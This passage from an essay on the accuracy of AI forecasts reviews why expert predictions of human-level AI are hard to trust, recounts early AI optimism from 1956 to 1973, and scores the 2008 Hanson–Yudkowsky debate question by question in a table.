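The differences among the groups do not show which was most accurate. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

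Armstrong and Sotala's reasons for distrusting such forecasts do not depend on the spreadsheet. Experts do best on repeated tasks that give them quick feedback, and nobody gets quick feedback on a forecast about human-level AI. Feedback may also explain why the machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's contests improved after a year. They also distinguished progress by steady work, which is fairly predictable, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second was the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof was a huge surprise even to people less sceptical than Marcus, as Häggström (2026) observes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

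Political forecasting also gives reason for caution about experts. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a major study found that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and on some subjects could hardly beat a simple extrapolation of past rates. The specialists did do better than chance, though popular accounts of the study often leave this out. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) argued that AI might be easier to forecast because progress on many of its tasks had followed regular trends.

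The main danger in judging the earliest AI forecasts is relying on quotations that later writers exaggerated. In a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do "any work that a man can do", but he also expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. A 1970 magazine article quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

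In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. The field was therefore more cautious than its best-known forecasts suggest. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus's criticism persuasive at the time, which would have protected him from the early hype but also led him to doubt what digital computers could eventually do.

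### Scoring Hanson against Yudkowsky

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long public debate about whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it outpaced everyone else. They also disagreed about many nearer-term developments. A reviewer later read about 700 pages of their arguments and asked, for each question, whose followers would have been less surprised by events. This is an informal likelihood ratio, since the two men had rarely given probabilities.

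| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
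| Did progress depend heavily on computation? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |
| Would progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes | Unclear |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but saw a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Giving Cyc more weight, for example, would narrow his lead.

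Readers disagreed with individual verdicts, often because the original claims were imprecise. Engineers can attach a trained language model to a vision system, which looks like the sharing Hanson expected. But companies usually train each new model without reusing the last one, which some readers counted in Yudkowsky's favor. The reviewer left the question about human knowledge open. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so some readers thought Hanson had clearly won.

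A similar argument concerned how much computation AI needs. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. The reviewer pointed out that progress since 2012 had depended on enormous increases in computation. One reader replied that researchers in 2008 could have gone a long way on their own machines with today's algorithms. Another replied that running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. In December 2026, Kaplan said that better algorithms had recently contributed most to new capabilities. This supports Yudkowsky somewhat, but training the leading models still takes far more computation than he suggested.

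The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky gives some further evidence that favoring general methods and more computation was a sign of being right. Hanson expected computation to matter but saw promise in hand-entered knowledge, while Yudkowsky rejected hand-entered knowledge but expected computation to matter much less. The reviewer scored Yudkowsky as more accurate on hand-entered knowledge and Hanson as more accurate on computation.
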